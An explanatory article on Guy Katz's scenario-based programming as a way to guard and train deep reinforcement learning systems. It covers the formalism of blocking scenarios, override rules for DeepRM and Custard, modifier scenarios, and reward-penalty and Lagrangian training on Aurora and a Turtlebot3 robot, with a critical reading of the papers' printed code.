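# Guy Katz on scenario-based programming as a guard for learned systems

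## How scenario-based programming works and why Katz applied it to neural networks

Guy Katz is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on proving that software behaves correctly. He proposes running a trained neural network alongside rules, written by people who know the task, that can forbid some of the network's actions. Each rule is a scenario, a short piece of executable code that describes one thing the system should do or must not do. Building a whole program from scenarios is called scenario-based programming, though many papers call it scenario-based modeling or behavioral programming.

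Katz made the proposal in 2020 in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-based Modeling*, which applied scenarios to networks that were already trained. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, including Katz, applied the rules during training by lowering the network's reward when it picks a forbidden action.

### From Harel's group to neural networks

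Katz earned his master's degree (2012) and his doctorate under David Harel at the Weizmann Institute of Science. The Young Academy of Europe dates the doctorate to 2015, while Harel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists it under 2016. The *Curriculum Vitae* also gives the topic of Katz's master's work as "LSC repair and verification". LSC stands for live sequence charts, the language from which scenario-based programming grew.

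Engineers had long used message sequence charts, diagrams that show the messages parts of a system send each other and their order. Damm and Harel (2001), in *LSCs*, objected that nobody could tell whether such a chart showed everything the system does or only a sample. Their language lets a designer mark all or part of a chart as something that must happen or something that can happen. The "must" marking also lets a designer draw a scenario that must never happen, the feature Katz's later work relies on most. Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss introduced behavioral programming in 2010, according to Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel (2018). It applied the same principle in ordinary programming languages instead of diagrams, beginning with Java.

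Katz's early papers deal with faults in scenario-based programs. *Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs* (2012), by Harel, Katz and colleagues, shows how to fix such a program without changing its existing code. A model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, looks for runs that violate a requirement. For each bad run, the method adds a scenario that waits for the run's events to occur in order, then blocks the last event controlled by the program rather than its environment. The program then carries out another pending request instead. If that also leads to a violation, the procedure repeats.

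The paper proves, for programs without loops, that such a patch does not change any run that does not begin with the same events. A patch that blocked everything at the start would break no rule, since the program would do nothing, so the procedure also has to check that the patch has not created a new deadlock, a state in which every requested event is blocked and the program stops. Because the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the code, Katz (2013), in *On module-based abstraction and repair of behavioral programs*, replaced parts of the program with smaller approximations to keep verification and repair feasible.

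The 2012 patch, which watches events and blocks one of them, is recognizably the ancestor of the later guard. But a model checker can explore the states of a program made of scenarios, whereas a neural network is a large arithmetic formula with no such states. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes the result through an activation function, most simply the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

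As a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford, Katz worked on proving properties of that formula. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a tool that answers verification queries, which are questions about whether any input in a given range makes the network violate a given property. These queries are hard because each ReLU has two modes, positive or zero, so a network with n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ separate linear problems. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two modes only when necessary.

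The test case was a family of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLU nodes each. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017), the technique cut the combinations to check from 2³⁰⁰ to about a million. Katz and his co-authors could prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could handle, but they were still tiny. Katz and his co-authors also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

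Katz joined the Hebrew University in 2018, and both lines of work remain active. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, builds on *Reluplex*. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) had language models write the scenarios for a program that plays the board game Connect4. The models wrote one scenario at a time, and a person reviewed each before it was added to the program.

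### How a scenario-based program runs

The scenarios in a program run concurrently and do not communicate directly. They share only a list of events, which are named occurrences such as opening a tap by a small amount. Each scenario runs on its own until it reaches a synchronization point, where it pauses and declares which events it requests, which it waits for without requesting, and which it blocks.

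Once all the scenarios have paused, a central component called the event selection mechanism compares their declarations and triggers one event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for this event resume and run to their next synchronization point. The others stay paused with their declarations still in force, and the cycle starts again. Often several events qualify. Yerushalmi and colleagues list the common ways to choose among them: arbitrarily, at random, by fixed priorities, or by looking ahead to see which choice leads to a desired outcome.

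The formal definition is short. Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, define a scenario over a set of events E as a tuple

O = ⟨Q, q₀, δ, R, B⟩

Here Q is the set of the scenario's states, one for each synchronization point, and q₀ is the state it starts in. R(q) is the set of events it requests in state q, and B(q) the set it blocks there. The transition function δ gives the next state: if the scenario is in state q and event e occurs, it moves to δ(q, e). Waited-for events need no set of their own, because waiting for an event just means that δ leads somewhere new when the event occurs, and ignoring it means that δ leads back to the same state. (Katz's definition of 2020 allows δ to offer several possible next states; the 2023 version allows exactly one.)

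A program with n scenarios is, at any moment, in a combined state q = (q₁, …, qₙ). The events it can trigger there, the enabled events, are

E(q) = [R₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(qₙ)] − [B₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(qₙ)]

that is, everything that some scenario requests, minus everything that some scenario blocks. The mechanism picks one event e from this set, every scenario moves according to its own δ, and the program arrives in its next combined state. If the set is empty, the program stops.

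Under the formula, a single scenario that blocks an event prevails even if ten others request it. A scenario that only blocks events can therefore never make the program do something it could not have done before. This is reassuring in a safety rule, but blocking can also cause a deadlock by leaving no event to trigger.

The standard example in scenario-based programming is a water tank with a hot tap and a cold tap. The first scenario, AddHotWater, waits for a sensor to send the event WaterLow, then requests the event AddHot three times and goes back to waiting. If three additions turn out to be too little water, the designer writes a second scenario, AddColdWater, that does the same with AddCold. Both scenarios now respond to the same sensor reading, so the six additions can come in any of twenty orders. If the hot scenario has priority, all the hot water is added before the cold.

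Now someone asks for a steadier temperature. In most programs this would mean rewriting the two pieces so that they take turns. Here the designer adds a third scenario, Stability, with two states. In one it waits for AddHot while blocking AddCold; in the other it waits for AddCold while blocking AddHot. After a WaterLow event the program then runs like this:

| Step | Requested | Blocked by Stability | Triggered |
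| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 2 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 3 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 4 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 5 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 6 | AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |

At every step, exactly one requested event is not blocked, so hot and cold alternate whatever selection policy the mechanism uses. The code of the first two scenarios is unchanged, and neither refers to the third.

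In the same example, removing AddColdWater but keeping Stability causes a fault. After the first AddHot, Stability blocks AddHot and waits for an AddCold that no scenario requests any more, so the tank gets no more water. Each of the two remaining scenarios is sensible on its own, and the fault arises only from their combination.

### Agents that learn from reward

The networks that Katz and his colleagues guard come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each time step t of training, the agent receives the state sₜ of its environment and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a number, the reward. In Aurora, one such system, the agent's action sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and the state consists of readings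 such as recent throughput, delay and the share of lost packets.

The agent does not try to maximize the next reward alone. Its target is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35 percent of its full value. An agent with a small γ favors immediate rewards, while one with a γ near 1 will accept a loss now for a gain much later.

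Training produces a network that maps states to actions. If the possible actions are fixed, the network scores each one and the system carries out the action with the highest score. The network has no line of code for a rule such as "do not keep raising your rate at the expense of other senders". Designers who want that rule followed have to express it as a number in the reward and hope the agent learns it, or enforce it from outside the network.

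### Why add rules by hand

Katz's argument for enforcing rules from outside a neural network starts with the network's opacity. Engineers can measure that a network performs well, but they cannot read it to see why, so they cannot check it the way they would review a program. As an example of the danger, he cites image-recognition networks that looked excellent until researchers found that slight changes to a picture could fool them. Developers of learned systems had already begun to add override rules, which are hand-written corrections in ordinary code, wherever they noticed bad behavior. Katz wants to formalize this practice. Opacity also limits these rules, since each covers only a fault that somebody has already seen or thought of. He expects some faults to surface only after deployment, so he considers it very important that developers can add a scenario late without disturbing the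 others.

Yerushalmi and colleagues say that training is too expensive and slow to repeat whenever circumstances or requirements change. This is a good argument for a guard that runs beside a finished network, because adding a rule then only requires writing a scenario. It is a much weaker argument for their own method of applying scenarios during training, because every new rule requires another round of training.

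The remaining reason comes from Katz's own work on verification. An engineer who could prove a network safe would have little need for a guard, but such proofs are hard to scale. Each ReLU has two modes, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. *Reluplex* postponed this problem but did not remove it. Even if the proof tool finishes, when a property fails it gives the engineer an input on which the network misbehaves, but not a way to fix it. This happened with the aircraft networks. Katz told the Weizmann Institute of Science that every property they tested held except one, "which was later fixed".

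Repairing a fault in a scenario-based program is mechanical, because the counterexample is a list of events and the patch is a scenario that blocks the last one. A counterexample for a neural network is a list of input values, which doesn't show which weights to change or what else those changes would affect. A rule that blocks the bad action from outside the network leaves the weights as they are.

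## Blocking a trained network's actions while it runs

DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Jobs wait in a queue, and at each step a trained network either assigns processors and memory to one of them or passes, waiting for running jobs to finish and free their resources. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues report in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that DeepRM performs "comparably to state-of-the-art heuristics", the best scheduling methods people had designed by hand. But the network sometimes picks an empty slot in the queue and assigns resources to a job that does not exist.

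DeepRM's developers handled this in ordinary Python, with a check in the module that calls the network. If the chosen slot is empty, the code changes the choice to "pass". DeepRM and Pensieve, a learned system for streaming video, both contain other patches of this kind. Researchers have since found more undesirable behavior in DeepRM, which may require more patches.

Katz accepts that such patches are necessary but objects to the way people write them. As they pile up, the code becomes hard to follow and extend. It is also unclear which patch prevails when two apply at once, and whether one can undo the other. Suppose one patch turns an impossible assignment into a pass, and another, meant to keep the cluster busy, turns a second pass in a row into an assignment. The result then depends on which patch runs last. The conditions in these patches also tend to grow, he adds, until part of the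 system's logic sits where other developers would not think to look for it.

### Override rules and the network scenario

Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is an action. Whenever P and Q both hold, the system carries out α instead of the action the network selected.

His example is a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden nodes and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, each of which stands for an action. The input (1, 0) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so the system takes the higher-scoring action, y₁. The input (0, 1) gives y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 3, so it takes y₂. Now add the rule

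⟨x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, y₂⟩

On the input (1, 0), the condition P holds, since 1 > 0 and 0 < 1. Q is "true", so the rule applies whatever the outputs are and changes the choice from y₁ to y₂. If Q were "y₂ > 10" instead, the rule would not apply, because y₂ is 0. DeepRM's patch has the same form, with "slot i is empty" as P, "slot i has the highest score" as Q, and "pass" as α.

To run many such rules together, Katz puts the network itself into a scenario-based program, where a network scenario stands for it. One decision then goes like this:

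1. The sensor scenario requests an event that carries the network's input, such as the current state of the job queue.
2. The network scenario, which was waiting for that event, requests every possible output at once and blocks all events that are not outputs.
3. The rule scenarios were waiting for the same input. Each one inspects it and declares which outputs, if any, it blocks.
4. The event selection mechanism runs the real network and triggers the output with the highest score. If a scenario blocks that output, the mechanism takes the one with the next-highest score, and so on down the list.
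5. If the scenarios between them block every output, the program is in a deadlock and stops.

The network scenario requests every possible output because the rest of the program treats the network as a black box that will produce some output after each input, with no way to predict which. Under Katz's conventions, only the sensor scenario may request inputs, and only the network scenario may request outputs. Other scenarios may wait for either but may block only outputs. A rule therefore cannot keep an input from reaching the network or introduce an action that the network does not have, but it can force an action by blocking all the others. In the toy example, the rule scenario waits for the two input values and blocks y₁ if x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, which leaves only y₂.

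With blocking, the order in which a developer writes the rules doesn't matter, and no rule can lift another's block. Katz mentions two other styles of programming that could attach rules to a network from outside, publish-subscribe and aspect-oriented programming. Neither has a direct way to forbid an action, which is mostly what override rules do.

The scheme as described needs a separate event for each possible input, which is impossible when the inputs are real numbers. Katz therefore uses an extension in which an event can hold a value. One scenario might request e ≥ 5 while another blocks e ≥ 7. A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, could then trigger e = 6.

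A guard has to answer while the system is running, so the solver's speed matters. In *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Formal*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of events of this kind in BPpy, a Python library for scenario-based programming. In a puzzle about filling and emptying water buckets, the solver's running time stayed constant as the buckets got larger, while the running time of a version with a separate event for every state grew exponentially. But in a geometry problem with real-valued coordinates, the solver also slowed down considerably as the problem got harder.

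Katz thinks that adding more rules would not eventually make the network unnecessary, because a rule usually forbids something specific and leaves the network to rank whatever remains. The network's lower-ranked choices therefore matter when a rule blocks its top choice, whereas without a guard only the top score counts. A network that reliably finds the best action might still rank the others badly, and Katz does not test for this.

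### The rules for DeepRM and Custard

Katz wrote the DeepRM rule in C++, for a queue with five slots. Outputs y₁ to y₅ each assign resources to the job in the slot with the same number, and y₀ is the pass. The scenario waits for an input, checks which slots are empty, blocks the outputs for those slots, and goes back to waiting. Because it never blocks y₀, it cannot cause a deadlock by itself.

This is not quite the same repair as the Python patch. Imagine that jobs are waiting only in slots 1 and 3, and that the network produces the following scores (the numbers are invented):

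| Output | Meaning | Score | Blocked by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₀ | pass | 0.10 | no |
| y₁ | run job in slot 1 | 0.20 | no |
| y₂ | slot 2, empty | 0.40 | yes |
| y₃ | run job in slot 3 | 0.25 | no |
| y₄ | slot 4, empty | 0.03 | yes |
| y₅ | slot 5, empty | 0.02 | yes |

The network ranks y₂ highest. The Python patch replaces y₂ with a pass, so both jobs keep waiting. With the scenario, the mechanism moves down to y₃, and the job in slot 3 gets its resources. The scenario may well schedule jobs better, but Katz gives no figures for either version.

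The other rule is for Custard, a congestion controller that, like Aurora, reads the state of a computer network and picks how fast to send data. The concern is that Custard may be too cautious when conditions are steady, settling on one rate and never testing whether there is bandwidth for a higher one.

No single decision breaks this requirement. It is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen, as opposed to a safety property, which requires that something bad never happen. Another example is the requirement that a scheduler eventually run every waiting job. Liveness also matters for a network that keeps learning while in use, because once a rule has pushed it to try a new action, learning can reinforce that action if it turns out well.

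A rule that enforces such a property has to track past decisions, and a scenario can do so because its state carries over from one round to the next. The Custard scenario records the input and output of one round and compares the next nine rounds with them. If all ten are identical, it blocks the repeated output in the eleventh round, so the network has to choose a different one. Then the count starts again.

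Katz also suggests an alternative rule that needs no memory and blocks the output at random with a very low probability. If the rule blocks the output with probability p in each round, the chance that it never blocks it in k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.01, this chance is about 37 percent after 100 rounds and under 1 percent after 500. But the rule will sometimes interrupt the network when nothing is wrong.

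The Custard code is best read as a sketch. It forces the neural network to choose a different action but not necessarily a higher rate, so the network could respond by slowing down. It does not check that conditions are still the same in the eleventh round. It also looks for exact repetition, and readings from a live computer network would seldom match exactly ten times in a row. Katz notes that in practice the rule should perhaps apply only when conditions are good as well as steady.

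His 2020 paper prints the code for both rules but reports no measurements of the guarded systems, so it shows that people can write such rules compactly but not that the rules improve performance. *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021) added another case study and extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry over information from earlier inputs and so can produce different outputs for the same input.

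### Changing an action instead of blocking it

Ashrov and Katz tried the approach on Aurora, the congestion controller, and on the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. For Aurora, they wanted a mode where the sender yields bandwidth to other traffic, as a background download should when somebody on the same connection starts a video call. They built this mode from scenarios without changing the trained network. Katz and Elyasaf (2023), in *Guiding and Guarding Deep Learning for Autonomous Vehicles using Scenario-Based Programming*, describe this line of work as adding hand-crafted modules to an existing learned system.

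Blocking could not enforce one rule, which had to halve the sending rate the network picked, from x to x/2. To force x/2 by blocking, a scenario would have to block every rate except x/2, and that choice depends on x. But scenarios declare what they block before the mechanism triggers an event. They receive x only when the mechanism triggers it, and by then x is the sending rate. The DeepRM and Custard rules avoid this problem because what they block depends only on the current input or the record of past rounds.

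One way around the problem is to use proxy events, which treat the network's output as only a proposal. The halving scenario waits for the proposal, then requests a separate event that carries the final rate. This works, but any scenario that used to react to the network's output has to be edited to wait for the new event instead, and scenario-based programming was supposed to avoid such edits.

Ashrov and Katz therefore added the modifier scenario, which can inspect and replace the event that the mechanism is about to trigger. In the halving example, the mechanism selects x, the modifier scenario replaces it with x/2, and x/2 is the event that occurs. The other scenarios can stay as they are. A modifier scenario could also reproduce DeepRM's Python patch exactly, by replacing y₂ with y₀ when slot 2 is empty. Yaacov and colleagues note that BPpy can similarly change a network's actions before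 they reach the environment.

With this extra power, the order of the scenarios can matter again. If one modifier scenario halves the sending rate and another caps it at 4, the result depends on which runs first. When the network outputs 10, halving first gives 5 and then 4, while capping first gives 4 and then 2. A program with several modifier scenarios therefore needs a way to settle their order, which is the question Katz had raised about the Python patches.

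### Tests on the Turtlebot3 robot

The Turtlebot3 has to drive to a target without hitting anything. It senses obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by laser. One of Ashrov and Katz's rules blocks forward moves whenever the lidar distance falls below a set limit. Plain blocking is enough for this rule because the distance is part of the network's input.

Another rule rejects an action when the network's confidence in it is low. The rule uses the network's output and needs no information about the robot's surroundings, which makes it easy to apply to other systems. However, it can't block a wrong action when the network is confident in it.

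Ashrov and Katz tested the confidence rule on agents of very different quality, comparing collisions, successful runs and the number of steps. The rule helped, but it helped stronger agents less.

Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because an agent that already succeeds in most runs has few failures left to remove. Chance could also easily account for a small improvement. The test is therefore more informative about weak agents, which nobody would deploy, than about agents good enough to use.

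## Using scenarios to steer training

A guard leaves the network unchanged. If DeepRM's network picks an empty slot in some state of the queue, it will pick that slot again whenever the same state comes up, and the rule has to block it every time. Katz and his colleagues have also run scenarios during training. These scenarios reduce the agent's reward for a forbidden action instead of blocking it, so the agent learns to choose something else.

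In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Executable Specifications*, Yerushalmi (2023) presents this work as the main contribution of a doctoral dissertation that Harel and Katz supervised. The aim is to make the agent highly likely to follow the rules without reducing its performance.

### Lowering the reward for a forbidden action

Yerushalmi and colleagues pair each action of the agent with an event in a scenario-based program. One step of training then goes like this:

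1. The agent picks an action, and the environment computes a reward R for it.
2. The program checks whether any scenario currently blocks the matching event.
3. If none does, the agent receives R. If one does, the agent receives αR − Δ, where α is a constant between −1 and 1 and Δ is a penalty of zero or more.
4. Either way the event occurs, and the scenarios that were waiting for it move on. The program runs any events of its own until none is left, then waits for the agent's next action.

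In an ordinary scenario-based program a blocked event cannot occur, but during training it must be allowed to, because the agent has already acted and the scenarios must keep track of what it did. A deadlock therefore cannot interrupt training. If the scenarios block every action, the agent loses reward whatever it does.

For Aurora, Yerushalmi and colleagues set α to 0 and the penalty to 4.5. Suppose that raising the sending rate would have earned a reward of 3. If a scenario blocks the increase, the agent receives 0 × 3 − 4.5 = −4.5 instead. (The paper prints Δ as −4.5, which taken literally would pay the agent a bonus of 4.5 for breaking the rule.)

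When α is 0, the formula discards the original reward, so breaking the rule can reduce a loss. For example, if the increase would have earned −8, perhaps because the link was already congested, the formula raises the reward to −4.5. Setting α to 1 would avoid this, since the penalty would always be subtracted from the original reward.

Yerushalmi and colleagues chose the penalty size by trial and error. With penalties below 2 the agent did not learn the rule, and with penalties of 10 or more it had trouble learning its main task.

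The scenarios in this version can react only to the agent's actions, because they cannot access the environment's state. They can count how often Aurora raises its rate, for example, but could not express DeepRM's rule about empty slots, which depends on the queue.

### The test on Aurora

Aurora's developers had asked whether their agent could learn to share a link fairly with other senders. Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote one scenario to discourage the agent from raising its sending rate three times in a row. They then compared an agent trained with the scenario to one trained without it. Each training episode had 400 steps.

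| | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations per episode | 35–45 | 1–2 |
| Violations as a share of steps | 9–11% | 0.34% |
| Training epochs to reach a good policy | about 3,000 | about 40,000 |

Both agents ended up with a similar reward, but the one that also had to learn the rule took about thirteen times as long. A straight line fitted to its violations starts at about 2.2 per episode and barely falls, so it seems to have followed the rule almost from the beginning and spent the extra time on its main task. It may have hardly raised its rate early on, which would have avoided violations but taught it little about when a higher rate increases the reward.

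These rates come from training, when an agent still tries some actions at random. The finished agent might do better than 0.34 percent, or worse on networks unlike those it trained on. The test also counts rate increases, not the bandwidth left for other senders. An agent that raises its rate twice, holds it for one step and raises it twice more never breaks the rule but can still crowd out other senders.

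There is a further wrinkle in the printed code. According to the text, the scenario blocks a further increase after two in a row, so the third should bring the penalty. The code keeps a counter that starts at 0, and it adds the block only if the counter already stands at 2 when an increase arrives:

| Increase in a row | Counter before | Counter after | Reward for this increase | Next increase blocked? |
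| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0 | 1 | unchanged | no |
| second | 1 | 2 | unchanged | no |
| third | 2 | 2 | unchanged | yes |
| fourth | 2 | 2 | penalized | yes |

So the printed code penalizes the fourth increase in a row, one later than the text describes. Yerushalmi and colleagues counted three in a row as a violation. If they had trained with the printed code, the agent would have received no penalty for a third increase, and it is hard to see why runs of three would have almost disappeared. The code they ran probably matched the text.

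The journal version, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023), presents the method as a way to make an agent follow several constraints at once, again with congestion control as the test case. Having several constraints makes the penalty harder to choose, because the formula penalizes every violation equally, however serious, and a penalty that works for one rule may be too large or too small once there are three.

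### Three rules for the Turtlebot3

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) took violations out of the reward and counted them separately. They presented a revised version, *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, at a conference in 2024 and published it in 2025. It keeps the method and the main results.

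The experiments used a Turtlebot3 robot, which had to reach a target without a map. Its network takes seven lidar distances and two values for the target's position as input. The robot can move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and -1 for a collision. At every other step, it is three times the decrease in the robot's distance to the target, minus 0.001.

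Turning on the spot gains no distance, so a wasted turn costs only 0.001, and thirty of them cost 0.03. This is probably why agents that nearly always reached the target still turned far more than they needed to. Corsi and colleagues wrote a scenario against each of the bad habits they saw:

- After a left turn, block right turns until the robot moves forward, and the same with left and right swapped.
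- Block further turns in one direction once they add up to 180 degrees.
- If the target is straight ahead and the front lidar shows a clear path, block both turns.

The last rule depends on the robot's surroundings. The events now carry the lidar readings, so scenarios are no longer limited to the agent's own actions.

The code printed in the 2022 preprint again differs from the description. In the 180-degree rule, the first turn only sets the counter to 0 and the code adds the block after the eighth turn, so the robot can rotate by 240 degrees without penalty. The back-and-forth rule is too strict. If the robot turns left and then right, the code blocks left turns without lifting the block on right turns, so every turn counts as a violation until the robot moves forward. A guard would never reach this state, because it would have stopped the right turn. Code that works as a guard can therefore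 behave differently in training, where blocked events do occur.

### A limit for each rule

Each time the agent takes an action that rule k blocks, the cost for rule k goes up by 1. The total over an episode is the number of times the agent broke that rule. Training then has to solve

maximize J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every rule k

where π is the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, J(π) is the total reward it can expect, Cₖ(π) is the expected number of violations of rule k, and dₖ is the limit that the designer sets for that rule.

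The usual way to handle such limits is with Lagrange multipliers. Each rule gets a number λₖ ≥ 0 that acts as a price per violation, and the reward and the limits go into one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σₖ λₖ(Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

The policy changes to make L as large as possible, while the multipliers change to make it as small as possible. (Both versions of the paper print the maximum and minimum the other way round, which would mean training the agent to earn as little as it can.) In practice the two take turns making small steps, and the step for a multiplier is

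λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ))

where η sets the step size. Say the limit is 1 violation per episode, the agent commits 13, and η is 0.01. The price then rises by 0.12. It keeps rising until the agent gets below the limit, and after that it falls back toward zero. If λₖ never changed, the formula would amount to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation, which is what Yerushalmi and colleagues do when α is 1. The difference is that nobody has to guess the price in advance.

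Corsi and colleagues report that training with plain Lagrange multipliers reduced violations but never reached a high success rate. An untrained agent breaks rules constantly, so the penalties rise before it has learned to reach the target. And because all three of the robot's rules block only turns, a robot that always drives forward incurs no penalty before it hits a wall.

They made several changes to keep the reward from getting lost. One is a reward multiplier w, a weight on the reward that must be at least as large as all the rule weights together. (They call it α, but it has nothing to do with the α in the penalty formula.) The agent now maximizes wJ − Σₖ λₖCₖ. To keep the weights in proportion, they normalize the raw multipliers, written λ̃ₖ:

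λₖ = λ̃ₖ / (2 Σⱼ λ̃ⱼ) and w = 1 − Σₖ λₖ

They also start all multipliers at zero, so that w is 1 at first, and let them change only when the robot has succeeded in more than 60 percent of the last 100 episodes. Even then, the multipliers' learning rate is a tenth of the policy's.

According to the text, the rule weights can add up to at most one half, but the formula makes them add up to exactly one half whenever any of them is positive. Raw multipliers of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 become weights of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15, and so do multipliers a tenth of that size. The formula can shift weight between rules, but it cannot reduce their total weight as the agent improves unless every multiplier returns to zero.

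With a single rule, this gives λ = w = ½, which is roughly a fixed penalty of 1 per violation, applied only after a delay. If the code follows the formula, the delay may account for much of the effect. The code may instead normalize only when the sum exceeds one half, which would fit the text better.

### Results on the robot and the comparison with fixed penalties

Corsi and colleagues trained agents from more than 100 random seeds for each method, whereas the Aurora test used a single pair of agents. The success rate settled at around 87 percent on average with ordinary training and around 95 percent with the rules, whether training used only the back-and-forth rule or all three.

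In an average episode, the ordinary agents turned back and forth about 13 times, made about 3 turns beyond the 180-degree limit, and turned away from a clear path about 17 times. With all the rules active, these behaviors disappeared "almost completely". As with Aurora, the figures come from the learning curves. Corsi and colleagues also ran trained agents on a physical Turtlebot3, and the robot behaved much as it had in the simulator.

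They attribute the higher success rate to the expert knowledge in the rules. This is plausible, since a robot that swings left and right on the spot gets no closer to its target. But they also mention that ordinary training can produce agents that succeed about 95 percent of the time, so the rules may mainly have reduced the number of poor training runs.

For comparison, Corsi and colleagues trained agents with fixed penalties of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5 per violation. At 0.1, the robot reached its target about as often as with their own method but kept breaking the rules. At 1.0, it broke them much less but often failed to reach the target. A possible reason is that the reward function also subtracts 1 for a collision, so a robot that would make several forbidden turns on its way may lose less by crashing early.

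The comparison shows that a fixed penalty is hard to tune, which Yerushalmi and colleagues had already found with Aurora. It is weaker evidence that no fixed penalty would work, because the gap between 0.1 and 1.0 is wide. A fixed penalty that started only after the robot reached 60 percent success would have been a better comparison, because it would separate the effect of the delay from that of the multipliers.

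Corsi and colleagues' method has a practical advantage when the rules change. Adding a scenario to the fixed-penalty version may mean tuning the penalty again, whereas in their method the designer sets a limit for the new rule and training finds the penalty. But they tested no more than three rules at once.

Rules that depend on past actions cause a more basic difficulty. Reinforcement learning theory relies on the Markov assumption, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Under the back-and-forth rule, the cost of a right turn depends on whether the robot has just turned left. None of the network's nine inputs records that, so the network cannot distinguish cases that carry different costs. One remedy would be to give the network each scenario's current state as an extra input. Corsi and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

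Rules can also conflict with each other or with the task. In a guard, scenarios that block every action cause a deadlock, which somebody will notice. In training, the same conflict shows up only as a cost that does not fall, or as an overly cautious agent that follows the rules but neglects its task. Corsi and colleagues also expect the agent to have trouble learning rules it seldom breaks, because it gets little feedback on them. This is a drawback for safety, where the most important violations are often rare.

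They regard a cost of exactly zero as almost impossible to reach and treat each limit as the amount of violation allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Executable Specifications* that a verification tool found the trained agents to comply "in full".

This training method doesn't depend much on scenario-based programming itself. The learning algorithm needs only a yes or no from each rule at every step, and Corsi and colleagues note that any notation that can detect violations during training would work. Scenarios are a convenient way to write rules about sequences of actions, at least for people who know the notation.

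### Learning the rules from labeled mistakes

Both methods need someone who can state the rule. Carmel and Katz (2023) argue in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that engineers often recognize a bad decision without being able to say exactly what makes it bad. In their method, a person labels pairs of states and actions from a trained agent as desirable or undesirable. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that sorts new pairs the same way. Engineers can read and correct the tree, then retrain the agent with a lower reward whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable.

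To lower the reward, they multiply it by a number between 0 and 1 if it is positive and divide it by that number if it is negative. If the number is 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and −10 becomes −100. Unlike the formula with α = 0, this never makes a bad action more attractive, though it has almost no effect on rewards close to zero.

They tried it on three systems:

| System | Undesirable behavior | Reduction | Effect on reward | Added training time |
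| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | lowering the rate on a nearly perfect network | about 60% | same or better | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights at one intersection | giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | about 89% | better | about 11% per episode |
| The game Snake | turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | about 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

It is doubtful how far this replaces expert rules. For Aurora, Carmel and Katz used about 22,000 labeled pairs. They labeled a pair undesirable if the agent lowered its rate when latency was very low and the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all ten of the most recent readings. The finished tree agreed with the labels more than 99.5 percent of the time, and its thresholds were 1.195 and 1.2, so it had recovered the rule that produced the labels. This shows that a tree can learn a rule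 from examples when the rule is simple and already known. These experiments did not test the harder case, where engineers can only point at mistakes one by one.

The trees also evaluate one state and action at a time, so they cannot express a rule such as "no more than two increases in a row" unless the state records earlier actions. Carmel and Katz want to extend the method to sequences of decisions, and they name scenario-based programming as a possible replacement for the trees.

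## The safety argument and how far it has been checked

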